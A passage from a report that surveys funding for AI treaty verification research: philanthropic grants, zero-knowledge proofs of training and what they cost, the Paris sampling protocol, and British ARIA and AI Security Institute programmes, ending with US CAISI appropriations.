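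| Foresight Institute, coordination | 31 October 2026 | Grants of $30,000 to $100,000 | Cooperation between people and AI agents, human control, AI insurance |

Foresight's security funding call came closest to supporting verification directly. Foresight sought more efficient zero-knowledge proofs for AI auditing and governance, and computers with tamper-proof logs and hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running. Most of this funding would support technology that verification could use, although a project that applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI training would be verification research itself.

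According to the listing *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, Foresight Institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, which security shared with three other areas: neurotechnology, interactions between several AI systems, and automated research and forecasting. An equal split would give security about $1.1–1.4 million a year, but the split may not have been equal. Foresight's four examples of past security grants are for threat models, tests of AI hacking skills, security training and a database of incidents. None involves checking how a model was trained, so verification may have received none of the money.

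Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists among its grantees Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the MIRI study; Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*; and Fazl Barez, one of the Oxford authors. It gives no amounts and does not describe their projects. All three have also worked on other things, and Thiergart's entry gives an employer other than MIRI, so the names alone are not enough to count these as verification grants.

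The AI Safety Fund used the word "verification" in a different sense, seeking ways to establish which AI agent someone is dealing with and whether anybody has tampered with it. This is useful for a bank that lets agents make payments. It would not help much with a treaty, because an agent with a valid identity could be running on a model that its developer trained in secret. The call for proposals also covered watermarks for AI-generated images and text, which are even less relevant to a treaty.

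Schmidt Sciences offered the largest individual grants of the three funders, along with computing time and engineering support. Verification was not among its stated aims. A well-designed proposal might have fitted under "oversight", but Schmidt Sciences used that term to mean people supervising AI systems, not states inspecting each other.

Foresight Institute's 2026 call mentions "verification projects" alongside distributed oversight and agent monitoring, so the phrase probably refers to checks on agents. The call's AI insurance topic is more relevant, because Foresight wanted ways to inform outside assessors "without leaking lab secrets", which is very nearly the central problem of verification. But Foresight planned smaller grants for insurance than for its other subjects, and since review takes about three months, it will probably not announce awards before early 2027.

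### Why there is no reliable total

Estimates of how much general support goes to verification depend on how the money is divided. For example, a hypothetical institute receives $3 million a year in unrestricted grants and employs 15 researchers, two of whom spend the year on a verification study. Dividing the money by headcount assigns $400,000 to verification, while counting only the two salaries and some travel might give $250,000.

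A donor who gave $1 million of the $3 million might instead ask what would have happened without that gift. If the director would have kept the verification study and cut something else, the gift added nothing to verification. If the director would have cut the study first, the gift paid for all of it. Nobody can tell which from the accounts, because the director never had to make that choice.

Total philanthropic funding for AI risk doesn't narrow the estimate much either. Open Philanthropy estimated in about 2024 that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI was probably under $200 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.9–5.0 million for FlexHEG in 2024 would be at least 2.4% of that. If another 1% went to verification through general grants, that would be up to $2 million a year, and 5% would be up to $10 million, but there is no good reason to choose one percentage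 over the other.

The four policy studies would together have cost between $0.6 million and $4 million if each took one to four years of one person's work and a year of work costs $150,000 to $250,000 with overheads. Both assumptions are guesses. The lower end fits a study with two authors better than one with 27, and the estimate leaves out workshops, fellowships and shorter papers.

This is an estimate of cost, not money awarded, so it should not be counted in the totals for dedicated grants. There is no defensible range for the general grants as a whole. The institutes could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much staff time each study took.

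## Who pays for cryptographic proofs of training

The researcher with the $60,000 career grant from Coefficient Giving has a separate grant, worth roughly $32,000 to $96,000, for work on zero-knowledge proofs of training. This second grant is the clearest case of philanthropic funding specifically for this approach. Universities and blockchain companies seem to pay for most of the other research, usually for reasons that have little to do with AI treaties.

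### How a proof of training works

A developer first commits to its training data and starting weights by publishing a fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. A common way to make one is a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes each piece of data, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. The developer can later prove that a piece was in the original set by providing one hash from each level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion pieces.

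Next, the developer turns each training step into equations. In a training step, the model processes some data, the software works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and then it adjusts the weights. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient measures how the error changes with that weight. The equations need exact arithmetic, so most systems convert the model's decimals to whole numbers and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write with additions and multiplications. For these, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.

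The developer then proves that the equations hold. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a checker confirm a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. Both sides use the formula

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 3(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 5(1 − *x*)*y* + 2*x*(1 − *y*) + 7*xy*,

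which gives the four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up over *y* and sends the result, *p*(*x*) = 8 + *x*. The checker confirms that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 4, so the new target is *p*(4) = 12. The developer sends *q*(*y*) = *g*(4, *y*) = 14*y* − 1. The checker confirms that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
3. The checker picks a random *y*, say 3, which gives *q*(3) = 41. The developer proves from its commitment that *g*(4, 3) really is 41.

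If the developer had claimed 18, it would have needed a false *p*, such as 8 + 2*x*. This matches the true *p* only at *x* = 0, so a random choice of *x* almost certainly exposes the false claim. In real systems the checker chooses from about 10⁷⁶ values. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The developer still has to process all billion terms, which is why proving takes a lot of computation even when checking takes little.

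Finally, the developer links the proofs, so that each step starts with the weights from the end of the previous one, and compresses them into one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof of one step is 220 kilobytes and the final proof for a whole run is 4.1 megabytes. A laptop can check it in about 0.2 seconds.

Re-running parts of the training, as in Shavit's scheme, takes far less computing power. A checker who repeats 1% of the steps needs about 1% of what the original training used. But the checker has to see the weights and data, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret, and has to get the same results on different chips. Also in 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that convinces a checker of which data produced a set of weights.

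Neither method accounts for chips that the developer says nothing about, such as those behind the missing 3.5 million chip-days in the treaty example.

### How long proving takes

The first proofs of training covered very small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a statistical model with about 1,000 parameters. A year later, a system called Kaizen could prove the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, but it took 882 seconds per training step, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

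Research on proofs of training for language models has mostly covered LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that proves every part of a LoRA step. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) re-tested this system and several others on the same kind of chip.

| Work | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
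|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image model, 10 million parameters | One full training step | 882 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3–13 billion parameters | One LoRA step on one example | 122–249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Size not reported | One LoRA step | 17–31 s |
| Xia and colleagues' re-test of VeriLoRA | 7 billion parameters | One LoRA step | 38–253 s |
| Xia and colleagues' re-test of VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | One LoRA step | 45–327 s |
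| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | A finished model's test result | 41–59 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | A finished model's test result | 131 s |

These times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and left out different things. VeriLoRA's times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. With the commitments included, a step takes 278 seconds for the smallest model and 803 for the largest.

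Liang and colleagues save time by proving a finished model's test scores instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. The time this proof takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. The method could help enforce a rule that models must pass a safety test, but it can't show how much computation went into a model. The reported times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, so they are less reliable than a test of the complete system.

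Checking isn't always quick either. *VeriLoRA* reports checking times of less than 4 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues needed 40 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Running the training step on the same chip should take well under 40 seconds, so the proof would save the checker no time and its only advantage would be secrecy.

### What proving would add to a $100 million run

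VeriLoRA estimates that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the text. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it implies that the step took about 23 milliseconds without the proof. Running the model forwards on 2,048 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ multiplications and as many additions, which would take their A100 chip about 90 milliseconds at its peak speed. The step they timed may have covered only part of the model, so 1,000 is probably the safer figure.

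A $100 million training run with 100,000 steps costs $1,000 per step. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, on chips at the same price, then proving one step costs $1 million and proving all of them costs $100 billion. The total would be $1.1 trillion with a factor of 11,100, and $50 trillion with the factor of about 500,000 that Baker and colleagues have reportedly used.

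The developer could instead commit to every step and prove only the steps an auditor picks at random afterwards. The table uses the factor of 1,000 and assumes a proof of a false step always fails.

| Steps proved | Added cost | Chance of catching a developer who faked 10% of steps | Chance if it faked 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | $100 million | more than 99.9% | 63% |
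| 1,000 | $1 billion | practically 100% | more than 99.9% |
| All 100,000 | $100 billion | 100% | 100% |

Sampling greatly reduces the cost of checking, but a fairly reliable check would still double the cost of the run. The commitments also add overhead. Xia and colleagues mention a system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning so that trusted hardware can re-run samples of them later. The recording alone slowed training by 11–36%.

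### A cheaper protocol from Paris

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, researchers in Paris, argued that sampling within each step could cut the cost much further. Their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describes a protocol for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
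2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. Meanwhile, the auditor's network taps hash the traffic between the machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it at random. The developer re-runs that part from stored weights.
4. The developer feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that can prove a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The proof shows that the results match the earlier hashes and that the sampled calculations are correct.

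The taps guard against a forged training record. The protocol also keeps a public running total of operations. If the developer has promised to keep that total under a limit, it can't produce a valid proof for a step that would push the total over the limit.

For each matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the sample will miss it about 95% of the time, although the taps and other hashes might still catch the change. Nobody has worked out how much a cheat could gain from such small errors.

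The proof also differs from those of earlier systems, such as VeriLoRA, in covering the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips use rather than a whole-number approximation of it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the costs for a $100 million run of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the calculations exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
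| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs of sampled work | about $326,000 |
| Storing recent weights | about $50,000 a year |
| Proof of the first step | about $1,000 |
| **Total** | **roughly $2–10 million** |

The proofs are a small part of the total cost. Proving a full step would cost about $14,000 (1,024 chips for seven hours at $2 per chip-hour), compared with $1 million in the worked example. The $326,000 would pay for only ten full-step proofs, plus 10,600 checks of smaller pieces. An auditor enforcing only a limit on computation might spend as little as $15,000 to $25,000, while one checking 500 to 1,000 full steps would need $7–14 million.

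Most of the cost comes from making training runs exactly repeatable. AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make two otherwise identical runs differ slightly, and their hashes then wouldn't match. Forcing a fixed order slows the chips down. The team measured a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. The other figures in the table are estimates, as is the extrapolation from eight chips to thousands.

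The protocol doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These make up a lot of current AI development. The protocol also can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine.

The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. But they list thirteen unsolved problems, including how to prove the weight adjustments in a model with just one million parameters, using the arithmetic the chips actually perform. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. By November, Xia and colleagues were citing the preprint under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

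### The postdoctoral grant

The grant from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, pays for one of the preprint's three authors to continue this work as a postdoctoral researcher at Sorbonne University. The researcher requested $32,000 to $96,000, enough for 4 to 12 months at $8,000 a month. The monthly budget is made up of $6,000 in wages, $1,500 in expenses and $500 in overheads. Gavin Leech recommended the grant through grantmaking.ai and Manifund approved it, so it counts as awarded, but the final amount and the sum paid so far are not established.

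The first goal is a proof that a pre-training run stayed under a given number of operations. The researcher will design protocols, try to break them, and write formal versions that a computer can check, while others build the prototypes. According to the application, there may be no protocol that is both secure and affordable. Even then, the researcher expects to map the tradeoff between cost and security, which would help other funders decide whether to give up on the approach.

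Even a full year of the grant would come to less than a third of what the team expects to spend on sampled proofs for a single training run, and only about 2% of the 2024 FlexHEG round. One theorist needs far less money than a hardware company, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean funders have neglected the approach. But several of the thirteen problems need engineers and large clusters, which this grant can't pay for.

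### Universities, defence and blockchain companies

Funding for the other papers is harder to trace. Xia and colleagues work at Shenzhen University and credit no funder. Liang and colleagues come from Peking University, two universities in Singapore and a subsidiary of China Telecom. These institutions presumably paid at least some of the salaries. Much recent work on proofs for large language models comes from China and Singapore, whose institutions are largely absent from the philanthropic grant lists. This might help a treaty between the United States and China, since both sides would have experts who could check the mathematics.

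American public money has mainly supported the underlying cryptography. The National Science Foundation funds academic cryptography, and the defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called SIEVE in 2019 to make zero-knowledge proofs practical for much larger and more complex statements. It is not established how much of this money, if any, went to proofs of AI training. The British research agency ARIA also funds cryptography that could be useful here, and there are proposals for prizes for faster proofs.

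Companies have a commercial reason to check training. Gensyn, for example, runs a network that lets customers train models on strangers' machines, so customers need to know that the work was done. Its researchers wrote *Verde* (2025) with colleagues from New York University and the research arm of a16z crypto, a venture capital fund. In Verde, several providers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee settles the dispute by re-running a small part of the work, so the customer needs only one provider to be honest. Nexus, which combines AI with blockchains, has set up a laboratory whose aims include proofs for AI models, training and compliance.

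| Source of money | What it supports | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Proofs of training computation | About $32,000–96,000 awarded | Dedicated |
| Gensyn and a16z crypto | Checking training by re-running it | Not established | Enabling |
| Nexus | Proofs for AI and other software | Not established | Enabling |
| DARPA's SIEVE programme | Zero-knowledge proofs in general | Share for AI not established | Enabling |
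| National Science Foundation | Academic cryptography | Share for AI not established | Enabling |

The label for Gensyn is debatable because Verde does check how a model was trained. But Verde protects a customer who already has the data and wants the finished model. A treaty inspector would have neither the data nor the model, and a rival state wouldn't send its training job to several competing providers.

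### Would blockchain companies pay for it anyway?

Blockchains use zero-knowledge proofs to check transactions with little computation, and some companies have built their whole business on making the proofs faster. If they will keep doing so without philanthropic funding, a philanthropist's money might be better spent elsewhere. The Paris preprint offers some support for this view, because its example of a suitable zkVM is a product from RISC Zero, a company whose business developed around blockchains. Xia and colleagues likewise tested an open-source prover from the blockchain company Polyhedra.

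The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less optimistic. One of its essays calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI despite years of progress driven by blockchains, which have far less data to verify. The essay argues for building verification into chips, so its author has some reason to stress the weaknesses of cryptography. But the numbers mostly support the essay's claim. The largest test that Xia and colleagues found in their review of hardware for faster proofs had about a billion constraints (the equations to prove). A single training step in the Paris protocol has about 26 trillion, even after sampling has made it roughly 100,000 times smaller.

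AI also needs different kinds of proof. Of the 20 hardware designs in that review, nine mainly speed up two operations central to older proof systems. Provers for large language models rely more on sumcheck and table lookups, and none of the 20 designs is built around lookups. Only three teams tested their designs on neural networks, and none tested on a language model.

Speeding up one part of a proof often helps less than expected. One design made sumcheck about 8 times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because other parts became the bottleneck. It is therefore risky to assume that progress in blockchain hardware will carry over to AI.

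However, the gap is narrowing. Several recent designs target sumcheck, and researchers have started to run proofs on the parts of AI chips that multiply matrices. The company Attestable reports that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one chip. This is a proof of inference (the use of a finished model), which is much easier to prove than training. Proofs of inference are also easier to sell, because customers who pay for a large model want to know that they aren't getting a smaller one.

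Companies will therefore probably keep paying for general tools and for proofs of inference, but they are much less likely to pay for a proof that covers months of pre-training by a leading developer. The developer already knows what it did, and its customers mostly care about the finished product. The likely buyers are regulators and treaty partners, who aren't buying these proofs yet. Grants would probably add most for problems specific to this use, such as matching the traffic on a data centre's cables to the calculations in a proof.

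## British public money through ARIA and the AI Security Institute

Governments have more reason than companies to pay for research on proofs of training if regulators and treaty partners are the likely users. Britain has two public bodies that could fund it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. ARIA's Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI programmes have a combined budget of about £109 million and are largely about proofs and trust, but none of the projects ARIA has named is clearly about checking how a company or state trains or runs AI.

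### How ARIA sets up a programme

ARIA has £800 million of government backing and considerable freedom to decide how to spend it. It gives much of that freedom to its programme directors. A director works within a broad field, which ARIA calls an opportunity space, and publishes a thesis to argue for one technical goal in that field. The director then splits the programme into tracks and invites applications for each.

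Scaling Trust followed this pattern. Its director, Alex Obadia, previously co-founded the blockchain company Flashbots. According to *Scaling Trust*, ARIA published the thesis in 2025 and funded short exploratory projects that winter. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) opened on 10 February and closed on 24 March. ARIA planned to choose the winners by 1 May and sign the contracts by 12 June, four months after the call opened.

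Experts from inside and outside ARIA review the proposals, but the director leads the selection and has to justify it internally. ARIA expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, and it considers how the chosen projects fit together. As in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, one enthusiast can get an unusual project funded, but an ARIA director shapes a whole programme rather than just a share of the budget.

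Each team agrees milestones with ARIA before it starts and discusses progress at least once a quarter. ARIA prefers projects that spend more than half their budget in Britain, though it also funds foreign teams. Scaling Trust teams must normally release their software under open-source licences. That condition would suit verification, because rival states would want to read the code of any device they had to trust.

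This system could help AI verification because one convinced director could start funding it without waiting for a ministry to make it a priority. A director can also move money away just as quickly, as happened in Safeguarded AI.

### Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust has a budget of £49.8 million. It aims to let AI agents, which act for people or companies, deal safely with other agents that may try to cheat them.

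Suppose a hospital's agent wants to buy gloves from a supplier's agent. The hospital would pay up to £40 a box and the supplier would accept £35, but neither wants to reveal its limit. ARIA's call breaks this kind of problem into stages:

1. Each agent turns its owner's wishes into a security policy, such as "never reveal the limit".
2. The agents negotiate shared rules that satisfy both policies.
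3. They design a protocol as if they had a trusted third party, who would look at both limits and reply only that a deal is or isn't possible. They then replace the third party with cryptography.
4. Each agent gives its owner a short, convincing report of what happened.

Similar cryptography could help with a treaty by showing that a declared training run of 1.5 million chip-days is under a limit of 2 million without revealing the exact figure. But the protocol only compares the numbers the two sides enter. The hospital could enter a false limit, and a state could leave 3.5 million chip-days undeclared. Catching that would require special hardware or monitoring at the data centre, which most of the programme's tools are not designed for.

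The fundamental research track comes closer. It covers tamper-resistant hardware, for example in sensors, and short proofs that a computation ran correctly. A team building an enclosure for AI chips might have qualified if it could show that AI agents would benefit. ARIA confirmed in its *Scaling Trust* FAQ that hardware security was in scope, but it also told applicants that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too much on safety would be at a disadvantage.

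ARIA expects the programme's technologies to start at readiness levels 3 to 5 and wants to bring them to level 7. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped to bring the components of FlexHEG to about the same level, though FlexHEG has a different purpose.

The February call gave enough detail to work out roughly how much ARIA expected to award.

| Type of award | Teams expected | Amount per team | Implied total |
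|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | 4–6 | £200,000–2 million | £0.8–12 million |
| Research centres | 3 | About £2–3 million | £6–9 million |
| Exploratory research | 4–12 | About £100,000–300,000 | £0.4–3.6 million |
| **Total** | **11–21** | | **£7.2–24.6 million** |

Much of the remaining budget is for later calls and for the Arena, a public competition in which agents attempt tasks together. ARIA will score agents on whether they complete the task and keep to their security policies. Red teams can also enter, solely to make other agents break their policies. The initial prize pool is £8 million, including £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season.

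Verification methods badly need this kind of testing too. ARIA can add challenges every quarter, so it could add one in which an agent running a simulated data centre tries to deceive an inspector.

ARIA's *Funded projects* names seven tooling projects and describes two theory teams, but gives no amounts. The nine awards would total £1.6 million at the call's minimum grant sizes and £20 million at its maximum. ARIA has funded more tooling teams and far fewer theory teams than it expected. In December 2026 it was still advertising for three research centres, including one that would cover tamper-resistant hardware. That centre, at £2–3 million, is probably the programme's best opening for a verification team.

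The tooling projects include secure environments for running agents, watermarks hidden in the movements of robots, and software that designs and audits cryptographic protocols. One theory team is studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. The other is working on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof along with each answer. Such a proof would show that the answer was right, but not how the developer trained the model.

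ARIA also seems to have missed its June target for signing the Scaling Trust research grants. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers agreements worth over £25,000 that ARIA signed from April to June, lists only one for Scaling Trust, a £27,800 contract for community building.

ARIA has since switched to a rolling call for both programmes and planned £10 million for it. This sum presumably comes from the programmes' existing budgets, so adding it to them would count it twice. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the first applicants were due to hear by 30 November, and the cycle repeats every three months. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may skip a quarter.

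### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees of safety. Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple by May 2026, when ARIA published a new thesis. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan's larger aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

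For example, suppose an AI designs a controller for a regional power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including random events such as a failed power line. They also specify an acceptable risk of a blackout. The AI then has to supply a certificate along with the controller, and a small, trusted program checks it. One type of certificate is a formula that gives every state of the grid a risk score. The program confirms that

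- the score is never negative;
- every blackout state has a score of at least 1;
- the expected score never rises from one moment to the next while the controller is running.

If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, its chance of ever having a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000. Finding a suitable formula can take a lot of computing, but checking one takes much less.

This is formal verification, a mathematical proof about how a system behaves. It differs from AI verification, which checks claims about what a developer did. The certificate for the grid controller would still be valid even if the developer had trained the controller on twice the permitted number of chips. The certificate also applies only to the grid as the engineers modelled it, so the real risk could be much higher if they left out a common type of failure.

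ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of this work. It cancelled the award in late 2025, after funding up to five teams for 3.5 months to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the capabilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. Dalrymple also writes that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the teams. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

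The £18 million went instead to the programme's tooling, open-source software that lets large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main area for demonstrations, partly because it could no longer assume that dangerous AI would be kept from public release.

The programme also changed its thesis because Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient to AI. If states had agreed to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, each would have needed a way to check that the others were doing so. The original plan could therefore have created demand for AI verification. More secure software is useful with or without a treaty, but it creates much less of that demand.

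Some overlap remains because an inspector would face two problems that Ammann raises in the thesis. The first is how a regulator could know that a proof refers to the system actually in use. The second is how a company could share a proof without exposing secrets, and Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware as starting points. Both problems fall under the programme's work on society and institutions, for which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes six teams from fields such as economics and law. It is not established how much of the teams' funding goes to these questions.

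The cybersecurity work could help more directly. Through its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA is seeking working software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate red team will then attack the software. FlexHEG's checking processor and the gateway around a data centre would both need such software, since one bug might let an operator forge the records. A proof would remove one of the easier ways to cheat, but it would not protect against someone who physically opened the device, and it depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

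In April 2026, ARIA added £5.7 million to a contract with HASH, a start-up that has modelled pharmaceutical supply chains for Safeguarded AI, bringing the total to £6.5 million. The extension is larger than the whole 2024 FlexHEG round. ARIA doesn't say which programme paid for the extension, but Safeguarded AI is the most likely.

### How much of ARIA's money concerns AI verification

The project names are the best available guide to what ARIA has funded. The table includes the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list and 11 smaller grants from *Opportunity seeds*, a scheme that initially pays up to £500,000 for speculative ideas outside the main programmes.

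| Group of awards | Projects | Clearly about AI training, AI chips or compliance | Closest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Trust, tooling | 7 | 0 | Secure environments for agents |
| Scaling Trust, theory | 2 | 0 | Models that prove their answers |
| Safeguarded AI, theory | 22 | 0 | Certificates for AI controllers |
| Seed grants on physical verification | 11 | 0 | Physical features that are hard to copy |
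| **Total** | **42** | **0** | |

The best estimate of ARIA's dedicated funding for AI verification is therefore zero for these 42 projects. Both programmes are better described as funding research that verification could build on. Only part of each would be useful for that, because proofs about power grids and watermarks for robots have little to do with a treaty on AI training.

Project titles can be misleading, and a general cryptography project might include some work on AI training. But misclassifying one project would make little difference. If one of the seven Scaling Trust tooling projects turned out to be about verification, it would add at most £2 million under the terms of the call. The table also leaves out several groups, including Safeguarded AI's infrastructure teams and its six teams on society and institutions.

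Two of the seed grants fund work on physical unclonable functions, which are random physical features that identify an object because nobody can reproduce them. One project uses quantum dots and the other uses DNA. An inspector might use such a feature, much like the tamper-evident seals that Longview wanted, to confirm that nobody had swapped a sealed chip. But the seed projects as a group are for manufactured parts, biology, laboratory instruments and robots, so someone would still have to adapt the idea to AI chips.

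ARIA's payments to Amodo are harder to classify. Amodo received the second-largest share of the FlexHEG round, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page names it as one of three partners building the Arena. In May and June 2026, ARIA paid Amodo £605,128 in four instalments, which it recorded only as research funding. Some of this could have been for verification, but it could equally have been for the Arena or unrelated engineering, so it can't be counted as verification funding.

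Dedicated funding seems most likely to come from a second set of seed grants, which Ammann oversees. Ammann co-wrote the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, and ARIA says her work includes hardware guarantees and "safety claims between untrusting parties". ARIA staff also helped write a $30 million cost estimate for verification, so the agency has people who know the field. The number and subjects of the seed grants are not established. Ten grants at the usual limit would total £5 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on FlexHEG in 2024.

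### The AI Security Institute's budget

Baker and colleagues suggested government AI safety institutes as funders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a natural candidate because it already has technical staff, more than 100 as of mid-2026, and close relations with the leading companies. In mid-2026 it put its budget at £66 million per financial year. AISI tests leading models before their release and advises the government on the results.

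That £66 million mainly funds AISI's own laboratory rather than outside researchers. AISI separately reports more than £15 million for grants but doesn't say over what period, so the figure can't be treated as a share of one year's budget. AISI also receives in-kind support through priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, though the price of the machines is a poor guide to the value of the time its researchers use.

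AISI's examples of its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience, but not verification. Control research studies how people can oversee an AI system that may not share their aims. These overseers normally own the system or have full access to it, whereas a treaty inspector faces an owner who may be hiding things.

The institute's grant schemes include Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project, like Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research, is about whether AI does what its developers intend. It is unclear whether any of the three schemes has funded a verification project, so the total for dedicated verification funding should not include their money.

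AISI's testing could still become part of a verification system. In Liang and colleagues' method for proving a model's test scores, the auditor needs good questions, and AISI has years of practice writing them.

The AI Security Institute's access to models depends on close collaboration with AI companies. This works well while the companies want to cooperate, but a verification system has to work even when they don't. Building one would also require skills in chips, networks and physical security that model testing does not.

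### The government's plans in late 2026

A government AI plan from October 2026 includes £120 million for the institute, which is less than two years of its running costs at the mid-2026 rate of £66 million a year. This is announced funding for an organisation with many tasks, and no share for verification is established. If AISI set aside 5% for verification, the £6 million would be more than the entire 2024 FlexHEG round.

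The government also issued a call for information on secure AI infrastructure in January 2026. Officials use such calls to gather evidence from companies and researchers, often before deciding what to buy or fund. The call could lead to spending on secure hardware that verification might later use, but it is not a grant.

In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. His office said that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency, and that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. "Independent checks" is the part closest to verification, but it could mean anything from an outside audit of a company's paperwork to devices on a data centre's cables. An audit needs little new technology, while the devices would need several years of research, so funding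 for them would have to start well before states had agreed on the text.

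## Public money in the United States and other countries

Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, up to $10 million a year, compared with the British institute's £66 million. It is unclear whether any of the $10 million pays for verification research. There is also no clear evidence that another American agency has run a research programme dedicated to AI verification since 2023.

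### What Congress gives CAISI

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models and helps write technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

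For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of this is for CAISI to advance AI research, standards and testing, according to the agreement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request for more money, gives the same two figures. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, from the grants website Granted AI, also puts CAISI's funding at the $10 million level for 2024 and 2025, which would bring the three-year total to about $30 million.

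All of this is permission to spend, so it is closest to announced money. The $10 million is a ceiling, and NIST was slow to start on the year's budget. The executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan on 27 March 2026, almost halfway through the fiscal year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). It is unclear how much CAISI eventually spent, or whether it awarded any of the money as research grants. Because Congress described the purpose so broadly, the money counts as partial at best.

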